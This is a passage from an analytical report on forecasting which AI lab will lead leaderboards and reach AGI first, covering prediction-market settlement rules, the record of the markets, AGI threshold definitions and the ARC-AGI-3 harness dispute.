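| B | 33% | 36% |
| C | 15% | 24% |

C is the most likely to release a model but the least likely to lead. Reversing the tie-break lowers A's chance of leading by twelve percentage points, because the scores are whole numbers and often tie.

A leader is most likely to be overtaken when its rivals are due for a release and it isn't, so A's chances don't simply decline with time. A is certain to lead if nobody releases anything, and it would lead 81% of the time if each lab had released exactly one new model. Its chance on day 60 is only 52% because B and C will probably have launched by then and A probably won't have.

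With 10,000 runs, the random error in each probability is about half a percentage point, so most of the error comes from the inputs. One likely mistake is drawing the labs' dates independently. For example, adding a 20% chance of a pause that stops all three labs raises A's probability to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.52, or about 62%.

### How the betting markets settle

Polymarket and Kalshi are exchanges where traders buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 97 cents implies a probability of about 97%. Both run monthly markets on the "best AI model" and settle them using Arena's text leaderboard, which ranks models by users' votes. DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November’s best AI model* (2026) sets out the rules for December 2026.

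| | Polymarket | Kalshi |
|---|---|---|
| What a contract names | A company | A single model |
| Time of the check, 31 December | Noon, New York time | 10 a.m., New York time |
| Style control | Removed | Removed |
| First criterion | Rank | Rank (UB) |
| If tied | Arena score, including hidden decimals | Arena score |
| If still tied | Alphabetical order of companies | More votes, then earlier release |

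Arena by default applies style control, a statistical adjustment for features such as an answer's length and formatting. A trader who just reads the first name on the leaderboard may therefore be using the wrong table. In November 2025 Polymarket ran a second market that used the default setting, according to *Which company has top AI model end of November?* on Accrue, a site that reproduces Polymarket's rules. Kalshi's *TOPMODEL* terms specify the hour and the tie-breaks but don't mention style control.

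The "UB" in Rank (UB) stands for upper bound. A model's rank is one plus the number of models that are statistically better than it, which means the bottom of their error range is above the top of its own, so many models can share first place. In the table for 23–29 November in IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), which appears to use the default style setting, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has 1,527 points, give or take 10, and Meta's Muse Wonder has 1,512, give or take 6. Their ranges overlap by one point, and by this definition Muse Wonder shares first place with three Google models.

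This looks as if it could change the winner, but it can't. No model can be statistically better than the one with the highest score, so that model always has rank 1, and the score then breaks the tie in its favour. Polymarket's weekly markets switched from score to rank between Accrue's *Best AI model on April 17?* and Accrue's *Best AI model on May 8*. On this definition of rank, the switch made no difference to who wins. The other rules can make a difference:

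- **Decimals.** Gemini 4 Neon and Muse Wonder both show 1,512 points. If two models tied like this for first place and the rules used only the displayed score, the alphabet would put Google ahead of Meta. With hidden decimals, Meta could win.
- **Models or companies.** In July, September and October 2026 every contract on Kalshi settled at "no" because the exchange had not listed the winning model. Someone who bought all the Claude contracts there in July lost, although Polymarket paid out on Anthropic.
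- **The two-hour gap.** A new leader that appears at 11 a.m. on 31 December would win on Polymarket and not on Kalshi.

Kalshi has also offered a contract that pays if a company has the top-ranked model on any day before a deadline. More than one company can meet that condition, so the simulation has to record every lab that led at any point in a run, not just the leader at the end.

A simulation of the Arena markets also can't assume, as the invented example did, that every new model improves on the last. On Arena, the gain from a new release is often close to zero or negative. Versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, won the Kalshi market every month through June. By late November, Anthropic had released at least seven newer Opus and Fable models. The best of them, Opus 5.5, scored four points above Opus 4.6, and four of the others scored below Opus 4.6.

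New models also need votes before Arena ranks them. Claude Fable 5.2 went on sale on 9 November but did not appear in the text table until IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) for 16–22 November. A model released in the last week of a month may therefore be too late to be ranked by month's end, so the simulation should add a randomly drawn listing delay to each release date.

### Three answers in November 2026

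On 24 November 2026, six days before the November markets closed, Polymarket traders gave Google a 97.25% chance of leading and Anthropic 1.45%. Anthropic ranked first or close to first on other respected measures that day.

| Measure | Leader in late November 2026 | Next |
|---|---|---|
| Arena text table, style control removed | Gemini 4 Carbon, 1,539 | Gemini 4 Argon, 1,528 |
| Artificial Analysis index | Claude Fable 5.2, 65 | GPT-6.2 Astra, 62 |
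| ECI | Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, order not stated | – |

In a headline of 17 November, Artificial Analysis (2026) confirms that GPT-6.2 Astra ranks second. Fable 5.2's score of 65 comes from PYMNTS, and the ECI entry comes from Epoch AI's website. The Arena scores and market prices come from DeFi Rate, which collects the prices from the exchanges' data feeds.

These results are consistent. Carbon leads Fable 5.2 by 25 points in IT之家's table, so voters should prefer Carbon's answer about 54% of the time. Traders were almost certain of this small difference in popularity. The indexes measure success on hard tasks, where Fable 5.2 did better. Fable 5.2 also led Arena's separate table for web development.

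If asked in mid-November whether Google would have the best model at the end of the month, a forecaster should therefore have answered "very probably" for Arena and "very probably not" for the other two measures. Averaging these answers into a single probability of about a third would have been wrong for all three measures.

Disagreement of this kind is normal. In the 15 months from August 2025 to October 2026, OpenAI held the ECI record at the end of 11 months but never won the Polymarket market. In the other four months, the record holder also won the market. In January 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 first, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark*, but the Arena markets paid out on Google. In July, Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Opus 5 first while Epoch AI's scores put GPT-5.6 Sol ahead, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs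 well below Fable 5*. Epoch's September edition instead gives the July record to Claude Fable 5.

Which lab leads can also depend on the version of the index. Claude Fable 5.1 led GPT-6 Astra by 66 to 61 on the Artificial Analysis index a week before the two tied on version 4.3. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı* reports that version 4.2 had already cut that lead to 57 to 55. Version 5 put Astra ahead, although neither model had changed.

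### The markets' record

To test the markets properly, we would need their prices one, three and six months before each settlement. DeFi Rate lists the winners and trading volumes for 15 months but no earlier prices. Other sites quoted prices on scattered dates, and only three of those prices have a known result.

| Date of the price | Settlement | Favourite | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | End of 2025 | OpenAI, above 85% | Google |
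| August 2025 | End of 2025 | Google, 59% | Google |
| 25 April 2026 | End of April 2026 | Anthropic, 91% | Anthropic |

The first two are Kalshi prices reported in Cryptonews' *预测平台投资者押注Gemini成AI赢家 ChatGPT支持率不足20％*. The third comes from Orrery's *Will any AI model reach a Chatbot Arena score*, a copy of a Polymarket page. Mousterou (2025) also recorded a Polymarket price of 83% for Google on 3 January 2025, four weeks before settlement, but did not record the result.

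Three prices and two outcomes are too few to measure calibration. The 2024 price was badly wrong, with a Brier score of at least 0.72 on whether Google would win. In the other two cases, the favourite was already in first place, so the prices don't show that traders knew anything beyond what was on the leaderboard. Prices from late January and late September 2026, just before the winner changed, would be more informative.

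High trading volume doesn't show that traders were well informed about the leaders. Of the $29.0 million traded on Polymarket's January 2026 market, $14.8 million was on contracts for Meituan and Mistral, neither of which was a serious contender. Contracts for Google, OpenAI and Anthropic together accounted for $4.6 million, according to Accrue's *Which company has the best AI model end of January?*. Many traders were probably betting against companies like Meituan and Mistral for a small, nearly certain return.

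**Naming the current leader.** The obvious alternative to using a market price is to predict that the current leader will still lead later. We can test this rule on the same 15 Polymarket results. Google won from August 2025 to January 2026, Anthropic from February to September 2026, and Google again in October. The second row of the table applies the same rule to the lab that held the ECI record at the end of each month from February 2024 to October 2026.

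| The current leader still leads | One month later | Three months later | Six months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, Polymarket winners | 12 of 14 | 8 of 12 | 2 of 9 |
| ECI record | 23 of 32 | 15 of 30 | 16 of 27 |

On Arena, the rule forecasts well one month ahead and very badly six months ahead. But the winner changed only twice across the 15 results, and because the forecasts overlap, one change makes several of them wrong. Six of the seven failures at six months happened because Anthropic overtook Google in February 2026. The true success rate at six months could easily be 50%.

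On the ECI, always naming OpenAI would have been more accurate than naming the current leader. Forecasts made this way would have been right 22 times out of 30 three months ahead and 21 times out of 27 six months ahead, because OpenAI usually regained the record soon after losing it. But nobody could have been sure in early 2024 that this pattern would hold, and the same rule would have failed every month on Arena.

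These counts give a baseline for judging the markets. A forecaster who gave last month's Arena winner an 86% chance every month would have had a Brier score of 0.12 over the 14 months. The 86% comes from the same data, so the score slightly overstates the rule's accuracy. Even so, market prices a month ahead that score worse than 0.12 add no information beyond what the leaderboard already shows.

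The leader has kept first place 12 times out of 14. Laplace's rule adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to a short record, which makes this 13 out of 16 and gives Google an 81% chance of keeping first place at the end of December 2026. Both past changes came in a month when the new leader released a flagship model, Claude Opus 4.6 in February and Gemini 4 Argon in October. Google has three models at the top of the table, and Anthropic's releases have barely raised its Arena score since February. These facts support a somewhat higher estimate, perhaps 85 or 90%.

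### AI systems as forecasters of dates

A forecaster could also ask an AI system for the date. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI models forecast scientific advances. They collected 4,760 results published between January 2024 and March 2026 in eight fields and turned them into 17,429 questions. The questions cover whether an advance will happen by a certain month, which method will succeed, and when a result will appear. The main comparison uses only events that occurred after each model's training data ended.

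The six models were right about whether an advance would happen 43.5% to 52.6% of the time, although the lowest figure in the paper's own table is 45.3%. Answering "no" to every question would have been right 57% of the time. GPT-5.4, the newest model in the study, was right 49.1% of the time, but when asked to choose the successful method from four options, it was right 79.2% of the time.

Comparing the models with always answering "no" may be somewhat unfair to them. Their scores in the table are corrected for a general tendency to answer yes or no, so guessing would score 50%, whereas the 57% appears to be the uncorrected share of questions whose answer was "no". It is safer to conclude that the models did about as well as a coin toss.

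The questions also test a different skill from judging whether a lab will release a model by the end of the month. Many of the "no" cases are altered versions of a real finding, so a forecaster has to tell the real result from a plausible variant. One true result was that certain opioid-like drugs strengthened morphine's painkilling effect in mice without worsening its effects on breathing and the heart. GPT-5.4 rated this unlikely by December 2025 but rated a modified claim about the same drugs likely to come true.

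All six models tended to guess dates that were too late. Half of GPT-5.4's guesses were at least six and a half months late, and only 15% fell within three months of the right date. GPT-4o's median error was 26 months. Wu and colleagues scored each guess as e^(−0.1 × months of error), so an exact date scores 1 and a six-month error scores 0.55. GPT-5.4 averaged 0.27. Always giving the average date of the events would have scored 0.86.

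Part of this lateness comes from how the researchers chose the events, all of which had happened by March 2026. A forecaster who sensibly allowed for a result in 2027 or 2028 could only lose points, because the advances that took that long are not in the data. The average-date rule also has the advantage of using an average that nobody could have known beforehand. For GPT-5.4, all the events fall within about seven months, so any guess near the middle scores well.

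Letting GPT-5.4 search for material from before its cutoff raised its date score by only 0.07. Access to later material, which could contain the answer, added another 0.44. The models were also overconfident about whether advances would happen, with an average gap of 16 to 31 percentage points between their stated confidence and their accuracy.

People predicted 100 AI-related events better than GPT-4o when both had the same evidence. They answered 73% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, against 52.5% for the model, and scored 0.65 on dates, against 0.54. The participants were recruited after many of the events had happened and were told to skip any they recognised, but some may have half-remembered a result. The comparison is also weak evidence about current systems, because GPT-4o dates from May 2024 and was the worst of the six models at predicting dates in the main test.

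The models were better at timing advances in AI than in other fields, with an average date score of 0.48 against 0.20 for chemistry. But they all predicted too late a date on a question similar to the ones in this section. In April 2026 the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a test of how well AI agents operate a computer, was 79.6%, and the researchers asked when a model would reach 83%. Claude Opus 4.8 did so in May.

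## Choosing what counts as AGI

The arrival of AGI can be dated only after someone chooses an AGI threshold, the specific test or condition a system must meet to count as AGI. A benchmark result, such as the first 83% score on OSWorld-Verified, can be dated without that choice. In September 2026, two technology executives announced that AGI had arrived without choosing a threshold. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called the launch of GPT-6 Astra the beginning of "the AGI era" and added, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, then said that AGI had arrived. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026), neither man specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence.

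Forecasters can choose from at least six kinds of threshold for AGI. Some need a person to judge whether a system qualifies, and others are tests with a pass mark. Calculations in this section without a named source are our own.

### Thresholds that need a judge

In its Charter, OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The company doesn't say who decides when this has happened, whether "most" refers to tasks, jobs or wages, or whether physical work counts. A system that outperformed people at every desk job but couldn't stack a shelf would count as AGI under only some of these readings.

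In *Our vision for the future of AGI*, OpenAI also describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", a wording that doesn't mention work. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) repeats the company's AGI mission without defining the term.

Astra probably doesn't meet the Charter's definition. *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026) found no public evidence that it is better than people at most economically valuable work. Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, which OpenAI lists among its tests of professional work. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser reports that Ben Goertzel, a researcher who helped popularise the term AGI, says Astra does only what he could do himself, but faster. Goertzel means this as a criticism, but under the Charter speed might count in Astra's favour, because employers pay for it.

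OpenAI and Microsoft needed a firmer definition of AGI because, for years, their contract gave Microsoft rights that would end when OpenAI reached it. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the clause from 2019, when OpenAI agreed to license only its "pre-AGI technologies". The Information later reported that a 2023 agreement defined AGI as OpenAI systems able to earn its earliest investors the maximum profits they were entitled to, about $100 billion in total. Because this definition was based on profit rather than intelligence, a narrow but very profitable product could have qualified.

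In October 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Verification would have ended OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft, as well as Microsoft's right to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which was due to expire in 2030 anyway. OpenAI had a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft had a reason to dispute it, so an outside panel made sense. But Microsoft did not name the panel's members or specify the test they would apply in the announcement.

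The two companies changed the terms again on 27 April 2026. The payments now run through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032 (OpenAI, 2026). The announcement mentions neither AGI nor the panel. Willison concludes that the clause no longer applies, and *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* also links the new wording to the clause. This is an inference from a public summary, since the full contract is private, but the panel seems to have nothing left to decide.

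In *Levels of AGI*, Morris and colleagues (2023) defined a series of levels instead of a single threshold. They rate how well a system performs separately from how wide a range of tasks it can handle. A general system is "Emerging" if it is about as good as an unskilled person, and "Competent" if it reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks. "Expert" requires the 90th percentile, "Virtuoso" the 99th, and "Superhuman" means better than everyone. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, rated the ChatGPT of 2023 "Emerging" and thought "Competent" came closest to what many people mean by AGI. They didn't list the tasks, so two people could still place Astra on different levels.

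Occupational thresholds define AGI by whether machines could do people's jobs. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting contests), requires AGI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. The institute asks when most of its expert panel will agree that such a system exists.

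In its surveys of AI researchers, the research group AI Impacts asks when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It also asks when every occupation could be fully automated by the same standard. Both questions are about feasibility, so a job counts as automatable even if employers keep people in it.

### Thresholds made of tests

Anthony (2020) posted the best-known AGI question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, on Metaculus, a public forecasting site. It has four conditions. A later question, about the "first general AI system", has four harder ones.

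| Question | Condition | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general | Reliably pass a Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Silver Prize | In 2025, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of five-minute chats |
| Weakly general | Score 90% on Winograd schemas, which test common sense through ambiguous pronouns | GPT-4 scored 87.5% on one version in 2023 |
| Weakly general | Reach the 75th percentile on the maths part of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, from images of the pages | GPT-4 reached about the 89th percentile in 2023 |
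| Weakly general | Explore all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play | No accepted demonstration |
| First general | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try hard to expose the machine | No accepted demonstration |
| First general | Assemble a detailed model car from written instructions, using a robot | No accepted demonstration |
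| First general | Score at least 75% in every subject of the general-knowledge test MMLU and 90% on average | Leading models have averaged above 90% since 2024 |
| First general | Solve 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming test, at the first attempt | Developers rarely report it now |

A single system has to meet all four conditions. Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, an older version of the weakly general question, says the system must be able, for example, to describe its progress while playing the game. This rules out four specialised programs behind one menu. The full conditions for the harder question also appear in Manifold's copy of it, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, where people bet with play money.

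Some items on the lists are hard to settle, even though they look objective. The SAT condition allows fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data, and outsiders can't check this because the leading developers don't publish their data. The Loebner contest no longer takes place. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema et al., 2024) found errors in 57% of the MMLU virology questions it checked, so a model that answered every question correctly might score below 75% in that subject.

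Montezuma's Revenge may be the main obstacle to a "yes" on the easier question. On Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one trader bet on "no" because of the game and the requirement for a single system. Current models are probably close. GPT-5.6 Sol has finished Pokémon FireRed using only images of the screen, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). But that doesn't show it could time the jumps in Montezuma's Revenge, because a Pokémon player can take any amount of time over each move.

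Metaculus's older rules don't strictly require an independent test. A confident and credible statement by the developer that its system meets the conditions is enough. If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote. OpenAI or Google could therefore try to settle the question with a blog post, so forecasters are partly predicting whether either company will publish one.

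*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) counts an AI as AGI if it matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The paper divides cognition into ten abilities, following the theory behind many human intelligence tests, and makes each worth up to ten points. GPT-4 scored 27 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 57. The mathematics score rose from 4 to the full 10, but both models scored zero for storing long-term memories.

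The total's past growth is a poor basis for forecasting when it will reach 100, because one of its ten parts, memory storage, didn't improve at all between the two models. Unless models learn to store memories, the total can't go above 90, however quickly the other parts improve. Without that limit, the total would reach 100 early in 2029 if it kept rising at the same pace as between the two models, 30 points in 29 months.

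| Threshold | Who decides | Can outsiders check? | What it leaves out | Does a current system pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter | Nobody named | Only after agreeing what "most" means | A way to count work | Probably not |
| OpenAI–Microsoft contract | An expert panel until April 2026, now apparently nobody | No | Any published test | The question seems to have lapsed |
| "Competent" level | Whoever picks the tasks | Once the tasks are fixed | Physical tasks | Disputed |
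| Forecasting Research Institute | A majority of its panel | The vote, yes | Physical work | Almost certainly not |
| AI Impacts | Nobody, since it is a survey question | Hardly, given the number of jobs | Whether employers adopt the machines | No |
| Weakly general | The developer, or three judges if disputed | Mostly, but not the training data | Long projects and most paid work | Not accepted by October 2026 |
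| First general | Metaculus's staff | Yes, by demonstration | Long projects and learning on the job | Not accepted by October 2026 |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | The researchers who chose the tests and weights | Mostly | Physical skill and economic value | GPT-5 did not |

### How the threshold moves the date

Metaculus's medians change often, and stored copies from different days disagree, so a quoted median needs a date.

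| Date of copy | Weakly general | First general |
|---|---|---|
| 31 August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | – |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 |
| 26 February 2026 | – | April 2033 |
| 7 June 2026 | – | December 2032 |
| 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | – |
| 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |

The August 2025 figure comes from Metaculus's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020). The February figure comes from Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*, and the 7 June figure comes from Metaculus's *Will a major AI lab claim in 2025 that they have developed*. The other two copies from 2026 are lists of Metaculus questions, the later of which is from October.

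On 26 October, the two medians were three years and two months apart. About 1,800 people had forecast one question and 1,900 the other, and many were presumably the same people. Nearly all of the gap therefore comes from the questions' wording, probably much of it from the robot requirement.

The Forecasting Research Institute's medians are much later. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, in a survey from April and May, the median expert expected AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, to which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Without that assumption, the expert figures imply a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, so the date with even odds would be later.

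In June 2026, then, Metaculus and the expert panel were about 17 years apart. No one can divide this gap neatly into wording and opinion, because both the definition and the forecasters differ. Other comparisons change only one of them at a time:

- **Same people, different wording.** Apart from the two Metaculus questions, the best evidence is AI Impacts' 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, which Grace and colleagues (2024) report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Researchers who received the question about every task gave a median of 2047. Those who received the one about every occupation gave 2116. The survey assigned the questions at random, so the 69 years can't reflect different views of progress.
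- **Same wording, different people.** The Forecasting Research Institute's experts and superforecasters are three years apart.
- **Same wording, different dates.** The AI Impacts median for every task came forward by 13 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The Decoder reported that Metaculus's median for weakly general AI had moved from October 2042 to January 2026 in about a year.

The 69-year gap is especially odd because occupations consist of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can do every occupation too, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. Researchers apparently interpret the two questions differently. A forecaster who quotes "what AI researchers expect" can therefore give a date in this century or the next, depending on which question they use.

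News about AI and doubts about a question's fine print also affect the Metaculus medians differently. Between October 2025 and June 2026, the median for weakly general AI moved eight months later, while the median for the first general AI moved six months earlier. A change in how fast people expect AI to advance should move both in the same direction. Forecasters probably became less sure that anyone would run the odd tests required by the easier question, the one on weakly general AI. Between June and October 2026, when Astra came out, the two medians moved earlier by almost ten months and about two years respectively, which suggests that forecasters did change their views about AI progress.

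In the October list, the middle half of forecasts for weakly general AI began on 23 September 2026, a month before the date of the copy. If that date is right, forecasters put about a quarter of their probability on days that had already passed. This can be reasonable, because the question settles on the day a developer first described the system in public, even if the judges accept it much later. Some forecasters may think that Astra already qualifies, while others may not have updated their forecasts.

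Metaculus also asks how long it will take to get from weakly general AI to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The October median was 28 months. Adding that to September 2027 gives January 2030, ten months before the median for the *first general* AI. Medians of separate questions don't have to add up, and only 357 people answered this one, but the order still suggests that many forecasters think an AI could surpass human intelligence before it can build a model car, as the general AI question requires.

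### ARC-AGI-3 and the edge of the system

A threshold also has to specify what is being tested, because models run inside a harness during tests. The harness is the software that controls what input a model receives, which tools it can use and what information is kept between steps.

ARC-AGI-3, made by the ARC Prize Foundation, is a set of turn-based puzzle games in which players have to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. A model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% in the foundation's Standard harness. Astra scored 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness, which uses memory features that OpenAI designed.

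OpenAI had explained its objections to the standard method in July. After each move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest moves. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with compaction, in which the model summarises earlier work. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

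ARC Prize kept its Standard harness because it gives every developer's model the same simple interface and lets the model decide which notes to keep. The foundation believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. It also added the second harness to its leaderboard, with a separate label.

Memory made a larger difference than reasoning effort. Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with reasoning switched off, against 62.7% in the Standard harness at maximum effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that news reports, including TNW's own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison uses the Standard harness for both models, and 62.7% against 7.8% is still a very large gain.

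OpenAI said that Astra "saturates" the test. ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It had said when it launched the test that a full score wouldn't prove AGI. The foundation defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. The test's puzzle games cover a small part of that ability, and they have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

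The human standard also depends on which people are counted. People can collectively solve all of the games, but OpenAI estimates from the game records that the average human tester would score 48% on the public set. If the hidden games are about as hard, Astra beat the average tester even in the Standard harness. ARC Prize's own baseline is the median number of actions among people who finished a level, which excludes everyone who gave up.

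OpenAI has the better argument about what customers can use, since any developer can turn on the same memory features, but ARC Prize has the better argument about comparing models from different companies. The same disagreement affects the psychometric threshold. Hendrycks and colleagues object to counting a long working record as long-term memory, and on that view an AI that reads its own notes still lacks long-term memory. If a question mentions only "GPT-6 Astra", forecasters can't tell which view applies.

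### How the threshold moves the winner

Which developer gets credit for AGI can depend on the test, the pass mark and the harness. The table uses scores from OpenAI's launch page, ARC Prize and TNW. We picked the pass marks after seeing the scores, to show how much the answer depends on these choices.

| If AGI meant | First to pass, among the models compared |
|---|---|
| 90% on the mathematics test FrontierMath Tier 4 | OpenAI, with 97.6% |
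| 60% on Humanity's Last Exam, expert questions, with tools | Anthropic, while Astra has 57.2% |
| 95% on ARC-AGI-3 in the developer's own harness | OpenAI |
| 95% on ARC-AGI-3 in the Standard harness | Nobody yet |
| Every level of ARC-AGI-3 in anyone's harness | Possibly Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, in a harness built by Nvidia |
| A public claim by a company's president | OpenAI, if Brockman's remark counts |

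Opus 5, which came out six weeks before Astra, scored 30.2% in the Standard harness, and TNW reports that it cleared every level with Nvidia's software. The first to pass could be Anthropic, Nvidia or OpenAI, depending on when Nvidia got its result and whether the credit belongs to the model or the whole system.

According to TNW, Fortune found that OpenAI had changed five figures on its launch page after publishing it. The FrontierMath result for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. None of these changes would alter the table, but if the pass mark had been 85%, Claude Fable 5.1 would have passed in the morning and failed after the first change.

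Questions about whether a lab will claim AGI are no easier to settle than questions about scores. Metaculus resolved "no" on whether a major lab would claim AGI in 2025, and also on whether OpenAI would claim it for GPT-5 within 30 days of release. Brockman's remarks in 2026 would have been much harder to resolve, because he was speaking for himself and, as Bauschard notes, OpenAI never officially declared that it had built AGI.

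### Has AGI already arrived?

Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks (2026) argue in *Nature* that, by reasonable standards, current AI systems already have general intelligence. They point to conversation good enough to pass a Turing test, and to strong work in mathematics, science and programming. In their view, general intelligence doesn't require a humanlike way of thinking. It also doesn't require perfection, mastery of every subject or superhuman ability, since we call people intelligent without these.

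Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, dates the arrival of AGI even earlier. He told Musser, "We got AGI when we started to have language." His reason is that users could ask the first large language models to do an open-ended range of things. Like Morris and colleagues, he treats generality and skill as separate, so early language models could be general without being very good, while a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow.

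One objection is that these systems learn inefficiently. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would need to read far less than a person does, not the whole internet. Chen and colleagues can answer that inefficiency concerns how a system acquired an ability, not whether it has the ability. This answer works against Bach but less well against ARC Prize, whose definition of AGI includes efficient learning.

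Another objection is that AI still can't match people at some physical tasks. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. Elon Musk responded that superintelligence had arrived, though he identified no model or test, El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* reports. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that cars still can't drive themselves under all conditions, while most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* quotes a user who answered that self-driving taxis already carry passengers. But a taxi's software can't prove theorems, and most AGI thresholds require one system to do everything.

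AGI Society applied the same principle to OpenAI. The company's proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, another famous question in mathematics, came from an unreleased model, so it isn't evidence that Astra is AGI.

Chen and colleagues make a reasonable case for their threshold, but it can't help predict which developer will reach AGI first, because anyone who accepts it thinks AGI has already been reached. A forecaster who hears that "AGI is here" should ask which threshold the speaker means before changing any date.

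### Is AGI a milestone at all?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *AGI is not a milestone* that no point in AI's development will be a milestone like the atomic bomb, which either exploded or didn't and had immediate consequences. If AGI is defined by what a system can do, they argue, reaching it changes little at first, because companies have to build products around the system and people and institutions take years or decades to adapt. If AGI is defined by its effects on the economy, it can be recognized only in hindsight. Either way, an announcement that AGI has been reached gives a business or government little guidance on what to do next.

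The history of Microsoft's contract with OpenAI supports them. With billions of dollars at stake, the two companies tried a profit target and a panel, then switched to calendar dates and a cap.

The strongest reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that an AI developer doesn't have to wait for the rest of the economy to adopt its system. If the system could do the work of the developer's own researchers, the company could immediately use it to build the next one, so reaching that threshold might have consequences within months. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept this and still say that the threshold should then be automated research, which forecasters can ask about without mentioning AGI.

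Thresholds are also useful for making commitments in advance. Morris and colleagues defend their levels partly on these grounds, since each level brings different risks to prepare for. OpenAI's Charter, for example, commits the company to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first, and to help it instead. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

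That promise shows why a threshold is useful and why it needs to be precise. In October 2026, Metaculus put the median for weakly general AI less than a year away, so the field as a whole was well within the promise's two-year window. Under the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, the trigger was decades away. OpenAI could keep its promise under one definition and ignore it under the other. A threshold helps with planning only if the people who must act on it have agreed on it beforehand.

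### A rule for AGI questions

A good way to test an AGI question before publishing it is to have two people apply it separately to existing systems, and to rewrite it until they agree on every one. Good test cases from late 2026 are Astra in each of the two harnesses, Opus 5 inside Nvidia's software, Brockman's remark, and a mathematical proof from an unreleased model. If the two people disagree about any of these, they will probably also disagree about a future system that might qualify as AGI.

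Besides the usual details of measure, access and dates, the wording has to settle four things that cause most disputes about AGI:

- whether the model alone has to pass, or the model with its harness, and which harness
- whether one system has to meet every condition
- which people it has to match, such as the average tester, those who finished the task or a 90th-percentile professional
- who decides, which should be someone with no money riding on the answer

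One question that meets the rule is "On what date will ARC Prize first publish a verified score of at least 95% on the hidden games of ARC-AGI-3, in its Standard harness, for a model that any paying customer can use? If ARC Prize withdraws the test first, the question is void." One Astra result fails the score requirement, and the other fails the harness requirement. Opus 5 in Nvidia's software also fails, and Brockman's remark is irrelevant to the question.

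A model could pass such a precise test and still be unable to do most jobs. A broader question needs a panel to judge it. The question writer can name seven people in advance, give them a written definition, and have them vote every 31 December on whether a single system on sale meets it, with four votes deciding the result. Manifold's traders objected to leaving "weak AGI" to unnamed "industry experts", whom one trader considered biased. Naming the panel at least lets forecasters judge that bias before they bet.

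## How well the winners of past technology races were predicted

Forecasts of which developer will reach AGI first can't be checked yet, so evidence on how well people predict winners has to come from older races. In each of the five races below, officials or scientists made dated statements about who was ahead or when a rival would reach the goal. We calculated the intervals and ratios that have no named source.

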